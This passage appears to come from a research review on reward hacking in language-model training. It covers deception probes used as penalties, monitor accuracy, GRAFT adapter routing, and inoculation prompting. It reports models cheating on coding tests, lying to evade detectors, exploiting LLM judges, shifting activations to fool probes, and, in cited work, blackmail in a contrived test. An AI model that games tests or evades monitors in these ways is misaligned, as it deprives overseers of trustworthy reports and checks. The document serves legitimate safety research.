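In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model never started cheating, but its activations shifted anyway. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them wrongly. The model could therefore get more reward by changing how it represented honest work. By the end, the probe flagged almost none of the model's responses, but it also caught fewer cheating responses in a separate set, 48% compared with 89% before.

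A developer can avoid rewarding such shifts by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The score then depends only on the text, so the second term in the slope is zero. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, a method that does this to reduce hallucinations. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate when it ran alongside the probes, and the probes still worked on its own activations. A frozen copy can't prevent obfuscated policies, because their text evades the probe on the original model too.

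### Why staying close to the original model helps

If the reward r(y) depends only on the text, the model that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model is 10,000 times more likely to write an honest solution than an undetected cheat, and the cheat gets 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the cheat by e⁵, or about 148, so the trained model writes about 1.5 cheats for every 100 honest solutions. With β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model writes more than two cheats for every honest solution.

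A strong KL term therefore limits how far training can amplify a rare behaviour, which answers part of the critics' objection, but it limits rare skills in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues saw little loss of performance on short Python functions, though a developer who wants a model to learn something new may need a smaller β. The term also only helps if the original model is mostly honest.

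Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had found the same dependence on the KL term in a different setting. They simulated reviewers who prefer lies they don't notice and trained models on the resulting preferences. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than a truthful answer if t is above one third. But a model that tries many responses may learn which lies the detector tends to miss.

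Some models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, ended up lying more than 85% of the time. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the KL term was strong enough. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since DPO gives the model little chance to discover new kinds of lie.

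### How accurate does the monitor have to be?

The rewards that Wong and colleagues used make it possible to estimate when cheating pays. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. Suppose that cheating always passes the tests, honest attempts succeed with probability s, and the monitor is right with probability a, making its errors at random. The expected rewards are

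cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The model gets more reward for honesty if a > 1 − s/2, where a is the monitor's accuracy and s is the share of problems the model can solve. The model could initially solve about 20% of the standard problems, so the monitor would need to be more than 90% accurate. On an easier set, where the model could solve 49%, about 76% accuracy would be enough.

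Easier problems did reduce cheating, but this calculation can't fully explain why. Even without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the standard problems and in only 60% of runs on the easier ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers compete with the rewards for cheating. Doubling the training length on the easier problems made almost no difference.

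To separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its exploitable weaknesses, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping the true labels, which leaves no pattern for the model to exploit. They compared these with a deception probe and with Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that judged each response. The table applies the same calculation to each monitor's error rates before training, assuming a 35% success rate, about what the model had reached when cheating became established.

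| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Value of cheating | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Deception probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

From the beginning, cheating increased the model's reward even with the probe's penalty, so the penalty could fail without the model learning to evade the probe. By this calculation, the judge should have worked better than the 70% simulated monitor, but it did no better, and most runs still ended in cheating. The model had evidently learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

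Testing a judge in advance may not reveal this weakness. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, had almost the same accuracy and recall as Qwen3 235B before training, but models trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen3 235B.

Results also vary between versions of the same environment. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that, in an earlier version, a penalty from a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run. The probe outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, possibly because it detected early signs of cheating.

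### Penalising or discarding flagged responses

Wong and colleagues' models still cheated when the penalty was weak. With a strong penalty, proportional to the probe's score and weighted twice as heavily as the task reward, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag. The probe had become the main source of reward, so models gained more reward by avoiding its penalty than by solving the problem.

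Discarding flagged responses puts less pressure on the model, because the model learns nothing from them. But even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The labels counted a response as cheating only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced replacing tests.

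A more sensitive monitor can catch such borderline cases but raises more false alarms. Wong and colleagues tried this in a medical chat task where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. They discarded the responses that a probe flagged and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. The probe caught 75% of the sycophantic responses in a test set, but also flagged 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. Sycophancy fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy on the task fell by only about one point.

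The same approach worked much less well in a task that rewarded detailed biographies, where the model learned to invent facts. The probe caught 68% of bad responses before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, and the cheating rate fell by 9 percentage points. Penalties from a stronger language-model judge with a lower threshold, again with easier examples, reduced the rate by 86 points. Toxicity, sycophancy and invented facts are all fairly easy to label, and Wong and colleagues expect cheating in real deployments to be more varied and harder to characterise.

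### Keeping a detector in reserve

A model trained against a detector may satisfy it without being honest, so the developer needs another way to check the model. Baker and colleagues showed this problem in 2025 with visible reasoning. As Wong and colleagues summarise the result, penalising signs of reward hacking in that reasoning could hide the signs without stopping the behaviour.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, expects that after training a model against a frozen probe, a developer can probably still train a new probe that works. Wehner and Fritz's new probes did work after training of this kind. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which might teach the model to form representations that no probe can easily read, the outcome that fairness work aims for. The evidence on retraining is limited,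 but *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that retraining probes during the *Obfuscation Atlas* runs made little difference to honesty.

Commenters on Nanda's post objected that developers might use a method that appears to solve reward hacking and have no reliable detector left to check it. Nanda replied that interpretability covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. But holding out a similar detector for checking may not be enough. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against.

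The hidden tests in *The Obfuscation Atlas* were a more independent check because they measured whether a program worked, without relying on the model's activations or its description of the code. Such tests are harder to build for deception in open-ended conversation, where the developer may not know the right answer.

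## Can reward hacking be absorbed during reinforcement learning and then deleted?

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), the method that nearly eliminated cheating in the number game. The finished models rarely cheated, even in ways the monitor could not detect, but it is less clear that absorption was the reason. Earlier work had tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning only on a tiny gridworld agent.

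### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each layer contains a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP, and the adapters sit beside it:

block output = MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Here x is the block's input, g_R is the retain adapter's contribution, and g_F is the forget adapter's. Deleting the forget adapter removes the last term. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together add about 0.7% to the model's size. The adapters' output weights start at zero, so they have no effect at first.

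In each training step, the model writes a group of attempts at every prompt with both adapters active. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, with double weight. The doubling compensates for the blocked update to the retain adapter, which has the same number of parameters. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

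### One batch with the banana question

In one of the small test environments, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point, and each of four filler words ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite") earns another 0.1. The monitor flags every filler word except "indeed". Ward and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, but a group of four is enough to show the arithmetic.

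GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method they started from, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. GRAFT changes the average:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) / standard deviation of all rewards

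In this group the ordinary average is 0.825, the average of the two unflagged attempts is 1.05, and the standard deviation is 0.42. The last two columns of the table give each attempt's weight in updating each adapter.

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Ordinary advantage | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | +0.65 | 0 | +0.24 |
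| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | +0.65 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.72 | 0 | −4.52 |

The retain adapter learns nothing from either use of "actually". It gets a small push towards "indeed" and away from the plain answer because the monitor missed that word, so the update rule alone doesn't keep undetected cheats out of the retain adapter. The strongest lesson in the batch, that a banana isn't green, goes only to the forget adapter, which the developer will delete.

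The changed average matters most when flagged attempts get higher rewards than honest ones, as they usually do. Suppose two plain correct answers get a reward of 1.0 each and two answers containing "actually" get 1.1 each. The ordinary average is 1.05, so both plain answers have a negative advantage. Since the flagged answers can't update the retain adapter, its updates would only make correct answers less likely. Under GRAFT's average, both plain answers have an advantage of zero.

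GRAFT also changes the usual optimiser, Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If the monitor flags 90% of attempts, the retain adapter's gradient may shrink to about a tenth of its normal size, and Adam would scale it back up, cancelling much of the mask's effect. GRAFT instead estimates the size from the gradient that would have arisen without masking or doubling, so the retain adapter moves only about a tenth as far.

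### Training the part that will be deployed

All these updates train the two adapters together, but the finished model has only the retain adapter. GRAFT therefore adds anchor updates, which train only the retain adapter. For these updates, the model makes extra attempts with the forget adapter switched off, in an environment that should not reward cheating. For the number game, this environment was a set of LeetCode programming problems. Each round had 64 anchor attempts and 1,024 attempts at the game.

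For the small environments, Ward and colleagues struggled to design a separate anchor that was different enough from the original and still useful, so they reused the same questions and subtracted 2 points from flagged answers. In these anchor attempts, "actually yellow" earns −0.9 while "indeed yellow" still earns 1.1. A fifth of all attempts were anchor attempts, so this version of GRAFT trains the deployed part against the monitor, which brings back some of the incentive that routing was meant to avoid.

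### The number game

*Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced the number game to measure cheating exactly. An attempt counts as a cheat if the returned test passes but the solution is wrong. The model can cheat by writing a trivial test, removing the check on repeated integers, or swapping the problem's numbers for easier ones. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the demonstrations from *Countdown-Code*, after which it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. The fine-tuning made it find cheats more consistently during reinforcement learning. Their monitor caught every trivial test and nothing else.

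| Training | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 4.7% |
| Penalty for trivial tests | about 26%, by removing the check |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates, after deletion | 0.4% |

Before deletion, the GRAFT model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. The control run without routing shows that deleting half of the new neurons is not enough. GRAFT's figure is an average over eight training runs, while the other trained models had three each. The difference between GRAFT with and without anchors is too small to mean much.

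Ward and colleagues also simulated a developer who chooses among the finished models using only visible information. The developer scored each model by its reward on the returned tests minus twice its rate of detected cheating. With GRAFT excluded, the developer chose a model trained with the penalty, which actually cheated on 28% of attempts.

The paper gives two figures for how much GRAFT improved the model at the game. The main text reports a gain of roughly 16 percentage points in a clean version of the game, which has no test function to tamper with. An appendix table reports that "task performance" rose 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%, but doesn't define the measure. The table may count honest solutions to the ordinary prompts, where cheating is possible, in which case the two figures measure different things, but the paper doesn't confirm this. In the clean version, GRAFT performed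 about as well as the best alternatives.

The comparison is less informative about training stability. Two of the untreated model's three runs collapsed, but GRAFT ran at a third of that model's learning rate, and the lower rate may explain part of the difference. Ward and colleagues tuned the rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but not for inoculation prompting, in which the model is asked to cheat during training but not afterwards.

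GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting also depended on how often cheating was rewarded. In another version of the game, half the prompts included a statement that the test function was read-only, and tampering with it on those prompts earned no reward. The model could keep learning arithmetic on them even if it cheated on all the others. Every method reached about the same task performance, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on cheating.

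An adversarial method has also worked in this game. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a reward learned adversarially from demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. The resulting model rarely cheated and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. Its authors do not expect the method to work in every case, because it relies on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Neither paper compared the adversarial reward with GRAFT.

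### Does the forget adapter learn cheating in general?

Absorption can catch unfamiliar cheats only if the forget adapter learns something broader than one trick. Ward and colleagues tested for this by giving the models trained on the number game two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and a version of LeetCode in which cheating was possible.

| Training | HumanEval: cheats | HumanEval: score | LeetCode: cheats | LeetCode: score |
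|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Penalty for trivial tests | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Anchor environment only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers to the visible test. This cheat isn't possible in the number game, so the adapter had learned something that carried over to a new kind of cheat. Deleting the adapter returned cheating to about its original level. With the penalty, the model cheated on LeetCode about as often as the GRAFT model did before deletion.

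The generalisation was fragile. Ward and colleagues tried five more versions of the prompts that looked less like the number game. Hard-coding persisted in one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the forget adapter changed the cheating rate by at most about 2 points, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had evidently absorbed some useful programming skill.

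Training only in the anchor environment gave better scores than GRAFT on both sets of problems, with no more cheating. This is unsurprising for LeetCode, since the anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems, but anchor-only training improved scores on the number game only slightly. If a clean environment teaches the skill a developer wants, training there is simpler, so GRAFT is useful when the skill can be learned only in an environment that also rewards cheating.

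### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M in six environments with different kinds of cheat. The monitor had a fixed blind spot in each environment.

| Task | Rewarded cheat | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | Repeating it more than once | Repeats with other words between them |
| Add two numbers | The four filler words | Answers without "indeed" |
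| Sort a list | Copying it unsorted | Copies with commas or other marks added |
| Answer questions about objects | The four filler words | Answers with "indeed" as the only filler word |
| Answer questions about cities | The four filler words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions in a set tone | Six flattering words | Answers without "beautiful" |

Cheating earned no reward on half the prompts, and the model could learn to recognise those prompts. On questions about cities, for example, filler words were rewarded only if the city was in the Americas.

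On average across the six environments, GRAFT produced less cheating than any other trained model and did better than the original model at the intended tasks. Before deletion, the models used both detected and undetected cheats, so they had not learned to avoid the monitor. In some runs, the deployed part stopped cheating only after the reward had levelled off, so a developer who ended training when the reward stopped rising could have deployed a model that still cheated.

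The anchor attempts in these runs included a penalty, so the results are harder to attribute to routing alone. A separate test used no penalty, and its anchor environment was the prompts on which cheating earned nothing. The deployed models didn't cheat at all, even with 16 routed attempts for every anchor attempt. Models trained with a penalty still cheated in five of the six environments when half their attempts came from the anchor prompts. This is clearer evidence that routing suppresses cheating, but weaker evidence about learning the task, because the anchor prompts alone often taught the task better.

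Which cheats the monitor misses can determine whether GRAFT works. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected words in the addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in the tasks about cities and about answering in a set tone, where a substantial share of cheats remained detectable. However, the share detectable at the start of training doesn't reliably predict whether GRAFT will work. In the task about objects, the monitor initially missed four-fifths of the cheats, and GRAFT still worked. The result probably depends on which cheats become common during training.

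### When the monitor also misses cheats at random

In a further test, the monitor flagged each detectable cheat with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. At every probability, GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty did, but task performance was often worse. Even at 10%, GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably.

The one-feature model of absorption suggests why so few flags can be enough. In this model, a is what the forget adapter learns about cheating, b is what the retain adapter learns about it, and u is the share of cheats that go unflagged. Flagged cheats now raise a at double speed, so a and b grow in the ratio 2 − u to u. When they add up to 1, b = u/2. If the monitor flags only 10% of cheats, b is 0.45, and deleting the forget adapter removes 55% of what the model learned about cheating.

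Removing 55% of the learning can reduce the cheating rate by more than 55%. Suppose training raises the log-odds of cheating from −5 to 3, a rise in the rate from 0.7% to 95%. Keeping 45% of that rise in log-odds leaves them at −1.4, a rate of about 20%. This is only a rough guide, since reinforcement learning has no fixed target at which learning stops. Missing cheats at random is also easier to handle than consistently missing one kind, because the flagged cheats are then representative of the missed ones.

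### A coding agent trained on recorded cheating

The largest test, with Qwen3-32B, involved no reinforcement learning. Half of the programming transcripts contained cheating. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of the cheating transcripts (10% of all the data) and used them to update only the forget adapter. A random 1% of the unlabelled transcripts served as anchors, and the rest updated both adapters.

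When the prompt told the models to subvert the task, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and the one trained on perfectly filtered transcripts each cheated on roughly 30%. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered transcripts, and the researchers found no attempts to cheat when they read its transcripts.

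The gap between zero and 30% is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain. With no cheats in 99 attempts, the model's true rate under this prompt is probably below 3%. But each method had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The researchers also used only one elicitation prompt, the same one that had originally produced the cheating transcripts, although they removed it from the training data.

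GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared under ordinary instructions. Nearly every method, including the version without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The version without routing also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT.

A model trained on cheating can resist it better than one trained with the cheating filtered out, because filtering only avoids teaching new cheating and the original model already cheated when asked. Filtering can also fail to keep new traits out. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up from transcripts written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed tendencies such as blackmail in a contrived test, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not.

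GRAFT may also have trained the retain adapter to oppose cheating. About half of the transcripts contained cheating, so the full model would learn to cheat about half the time. The retain adapter learned only from the unlabelled transcripts, 44% of which contained cheating. That is below the full model's rate, so on average these transcripts would push the full model towards less cheating, while the labelled ones would keep pushing the forget adapter towards more.

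The one-feature model shows this drift. If the target is 1 for a cheat and 0 for honest work, a + b settles at 0.496, but at every step b falls by about 0.05 times the step size and a rises by the same amount. Deleting a then leaves b pushing against cheating with nothing to offset it. The anchors would eventually limit the drift, but they make up only 1% of the unlabelled data. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the result comes from learning an aversion to cheating as well as from removing a tendency to cheat. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction to cheat may not be desirable.

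### Three explanations for the missing cheats

Undetected cheats earn full reward and update the retain adapter, so something has to keep them rare or weaken their effect. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms for this: pre-empted exploration, inoculation and absorption.

A model that already earns full reward from a detected cheat has little to gain from other cheats, so it seldom tries them. This is called pre-empted exploration. It fits the number game, where the model learned trivial tests and the undetected cheats never spread. The 1.6% figure is therefore weak evidence for absorption, because the model produced few undetected cheats to absorb.

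This protection depends on undetected cheats staying rare, because GRAFT's changed average gives each one more influence on the retain adapter. In a group of 16 attempts, for example, 12 might write trivial tests, one might use an undetected cheat and three might fail, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Ordinary GRPO would give the undetected cheat an advantage of 0.48. GRAFT compares it only with the three failures, which raises its advantage to 1.92.

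Pre-emption also can't explain the results with recorded transcripts, where the model doesn't choose its training data, or the results in those small environments where the full model kept producing undetected cheats throughout. In the banana environment, the monitor's simplicity may have helped. The monitor flags any answer containing both "indeed" and "actually", so fewer uses of "indeed" reach the retain adapter when the full model combines the two words more often.

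In inoculation, the forget adapter already makes an undetected cheat likely, so the retain adapter has less to learn. When a model trains on recorded text, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct next token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the forget adapter raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the size of the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the retain adapter learns less. Cloud and colleagues counted this effect as part of absorption, and it is the only effect present in the one-feature model.

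Ward and colleagues use "absorption" more narrowly, for cases where the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update. Suppose a forget neuron responds to a cheat with strength 3 and a retain neuron with strength 1, and both feed the same output through adjustable weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its neuron's strength, and so is the effect of changing that weight. Each neuron's contribution therefore scales with the square of its strength, and the forget neuron accounts for 90% of the update's effect on the output.

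The evidence on these two mechanisms is thin. In the 32-billion-parameter test, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, which is a forget adapter that the researchers trained on the labelled cheats and then froze. Ward and colleagues infer that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain GRAFT's effect. But GRAFT's forget adapter keeps learning during training, so it may inoculate better without taking a larger share of the updates. In its own tests, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that frozen adapters balanced suppressing a trait and keeping wanted skills better than prompting or steering did, though the margins of error were wide.

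Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption in the narrow sense as weak. In exploratory runs in the small environments, they did not see the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues found with Spanish and English text.

Results with LoRA, a more common type of adapter that adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, hint indirectly that unequal shares matter. Ward and colleagues found that two LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than two sets of neurons. They point to the case where both corrections are unrestricted, so that the matrix becomes W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The slope of the loss is then the same for Δ₁ and Δ₂, so every unflagged attempt changes both equally. That would rule out unequal shares and could explain the weaker separation, but so could other differences between the two designs.

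### When a penalty is the better choice

GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. One possible reason is that deletion also removes useful skills. Another is that the model can cheat so often that it never learns the task. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded copying the list, so it copied on all of them and produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce. GRAFT couldn't prevent this because it leaves the reward for cheating in place. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

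Anchor updates are another possible weak point because they need an environment free of cheats, which a developer may not have. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the number game, but in the small environments, it reduced task performance to near zero in two cases and to below the original model's level in a third. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchor updates essential for large models too. They suggest using easier environments for these updates, because people can check them for loopholes more reliably.

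*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. All the monitors were artificial, and in the reinforcement-learning tests each was a fixed rule that flagged only real cheats. Real monitors also raise false alarms, as the deception probe in Wong and colleagues' experiments did on 10% of honest attempts. GRAFT would send what the model learned from those attempts to the forget adapter, and deleting the adapter would remove it. Ward and colleagues did not test language models as monitors, and such models make mistakes that are harder to describe than a word missing from a list.

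A developer can combine the two methods. Ward and colleagues suggest penalising what some monitors flag and routing what others flag. A penalty suits a monitor that is hard to fool, such as a hidden test of whether a program works, while routing suits one with known gaps, provided the cheats it catches are similar enough to those it misses.

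## Can a prompt, a steering vector or a separate model do the absorbing?

GRAFT needs a monitor to decide which attempts may update which parameters. Several other methods don't restrict updates this way and instead supply the unwanted behaviour from outside the weights that the developer will keep. The source can be a separate model, an instruction in the prompt, a vector added to the activations or an adapter trained beforehand. The developer trains with it in place and then removes it.

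In the one-feature model of absorption, a fixed helper replaces the trainable parameter a with a constant. If the helper supplies 0.9 of a target of 1, the error is 0.1 − b, so the kept parameter b ends at 0.1 instead of 1. The developer doesn't have to label individual examples, because they all update b in the same way, but does have to decide beforehand what the helper should supply.

### A helper model that takes the shortcut

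Language-understanding researchers were using helper models by 2019. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people hired to write the training sentences often created contradictions by adding "not", so a model can score well by detecting that word. It can also predict entailment whenever the two sentences contain the same words, which fails on "The man hit a dog" and "The dog hit a man". He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It was right on 61.8% of one test set, compared with 34.2% for always choosing the most common label.

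An adversary could try to strip such cues from the representation, but a model that can't represent "not" will misread many sentences. He, Zha and Wang argue that the word itself is harmless and only its link to the label is misleading. They therefore train a small bias-only model on the cues alone, freeze it, and train the main model as its partner. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed the same scheme independently. For each label, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

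combined probability ∝ main model's probability × helper's probability

The loss depends on the combined probability, but only the main model learns from it. After training, the main model works alone.

Suppose there are two possible labels. The main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the helper gives the right label 0.95. The combined probability of the right label is also 0.95. The slope of the loss with respect to the main model's score for that label has size 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the main model trained alone. If the helper strongly favours the wrong label and gives the right one only 0.05, the slope has size 0.95.

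Suppose the cue points to the right label in 95 of 100 examples. The 95 typical examples push the main model towards the cue with a total strength of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the five exceptions push it away with 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, leaving no net push towards the cue. Without the helper, the net push would be 95 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 45.

Clark and colleagues improved accuracy on all five of their tasks, measured on test sets where the shortcuts no longer work. On questions about images, accuracy rose by 12 points, compared with 3 in earlier work, and they report outperforming methods based on adversarial removal on this task. One version of their method has a setting that they chose using the test set, as the earlier work also did, so that version's results may be somewhat inflated.

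They also found a case where the scheme fails. In an artificial dataset, they put a cue at the start of each hypothesis and a marker at the end that showed whether the cue was reliable. The helper received only the cue, so it was overconfident whenever the marker indicated that the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to subtract the helper's prediction on those examples. Without the helper, it then gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when ignoring the cue would have given 33%. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the helper's prediction on each example fixed this and raised the figure to 34.5%.

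### Better answers, more readable shortcuts

None of this removes the cue from the main model's representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested how easily a new probe could detect the cue. They fine-tuned BERT with and without various helpers, using five random seeds for each method, and trained linear probes on the resulting representations. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, on data balanced between the two cases.

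Their main measure, compression, is based on the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels to someone who has the representations. Guessing takes one bit per label. A compression of 3.2 means the probe reduces this to 1/3.2, or about 0.31 bits. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract. The table's last column gives accuracy on pairs that share their words without entailment, where the shortcut always fails.

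| Training on the MNLI dataset | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Multiplied with a word-overlap helper | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Reweighted by a small general helper | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models on this dataset had higher compression than the ordinary one. On another dataset, SNLI, two did not, although they still handled the difficult pairs better. Mendelson and Belinkov also report that more robust models tend to have more extractable cues, with positive correlations in six of seven comparisons. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be significant at the usual 5% level. Varying the strength of a single method gives better evidence. The reweighting method multiplies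 each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the helper's probability for the right label. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made the cue steadily easier to extract.

These methods fail by the fairness standard because probe accuracy rises, though only by a few points. Adversarial training at least reduced what an attacker could read from the tweets.

The training objective explains much of this. It discourages the main model from basing its answer on the cue but never penalises it for representing the cue, and may even reward it for doing so. With γ = 2, an example on which the helper gives the right label a probability of 0.95 is weighted by only 0.0025, so the model learns mostly from pairs like the man and the dog. It can get those right more easily if it notices that the words match and then checks their order. The main model that subtracted its helper's guess also had to represent the cue to cancel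 it. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that more extractable cues may be useful for the task.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

With a large language model, an instruction can serve as the helper. In inoculation prompting, one of the methods compared with GRAFT, developers include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training and omit it afterwards. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

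In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. However, the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

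They then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, which covered insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction with wording similar to an effective one had no effect.

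*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) targeted a narrow behaviour, hard-coding the answer to the visible test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all did this, adding instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the prompts. The resulting models hard-coded less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions without an instruction. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the model had before training, presumably because even cheating solutions teach Python syntax.

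Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect:

final level = starting level + k × (level in the training data − level the instruction elicits)

The starting and final levels are measured without the instruction. The factor k is how much of a change learned with the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. It was close to 1 in a test on several personality traits. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery and the training data score 80. If an instruction already raises the model's score to 70, training adds only the remaining 10 points. With k close to 1, the model then scores about 20 without the instruction, instead of 80.

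The formula implies that instructions work better if they elicit more of the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues checked this in five cases, and in four of them the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The formula also predicts side effects. Telling a model to be playful also made it more empathetic, so inoculating against playfulness stopped it from learning empathy from the data.

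The fifth case doesn't fit the pattern. Qwen-2-7B had not yet learned to follow instructions before training, so none of the instructions elicited any hard-coding from it, yet they still worked. The model may have learned to follow them early in fine-tuning, or it may have learned to hard-code only when told to, in which case an instruction could still trigger the behaviour.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

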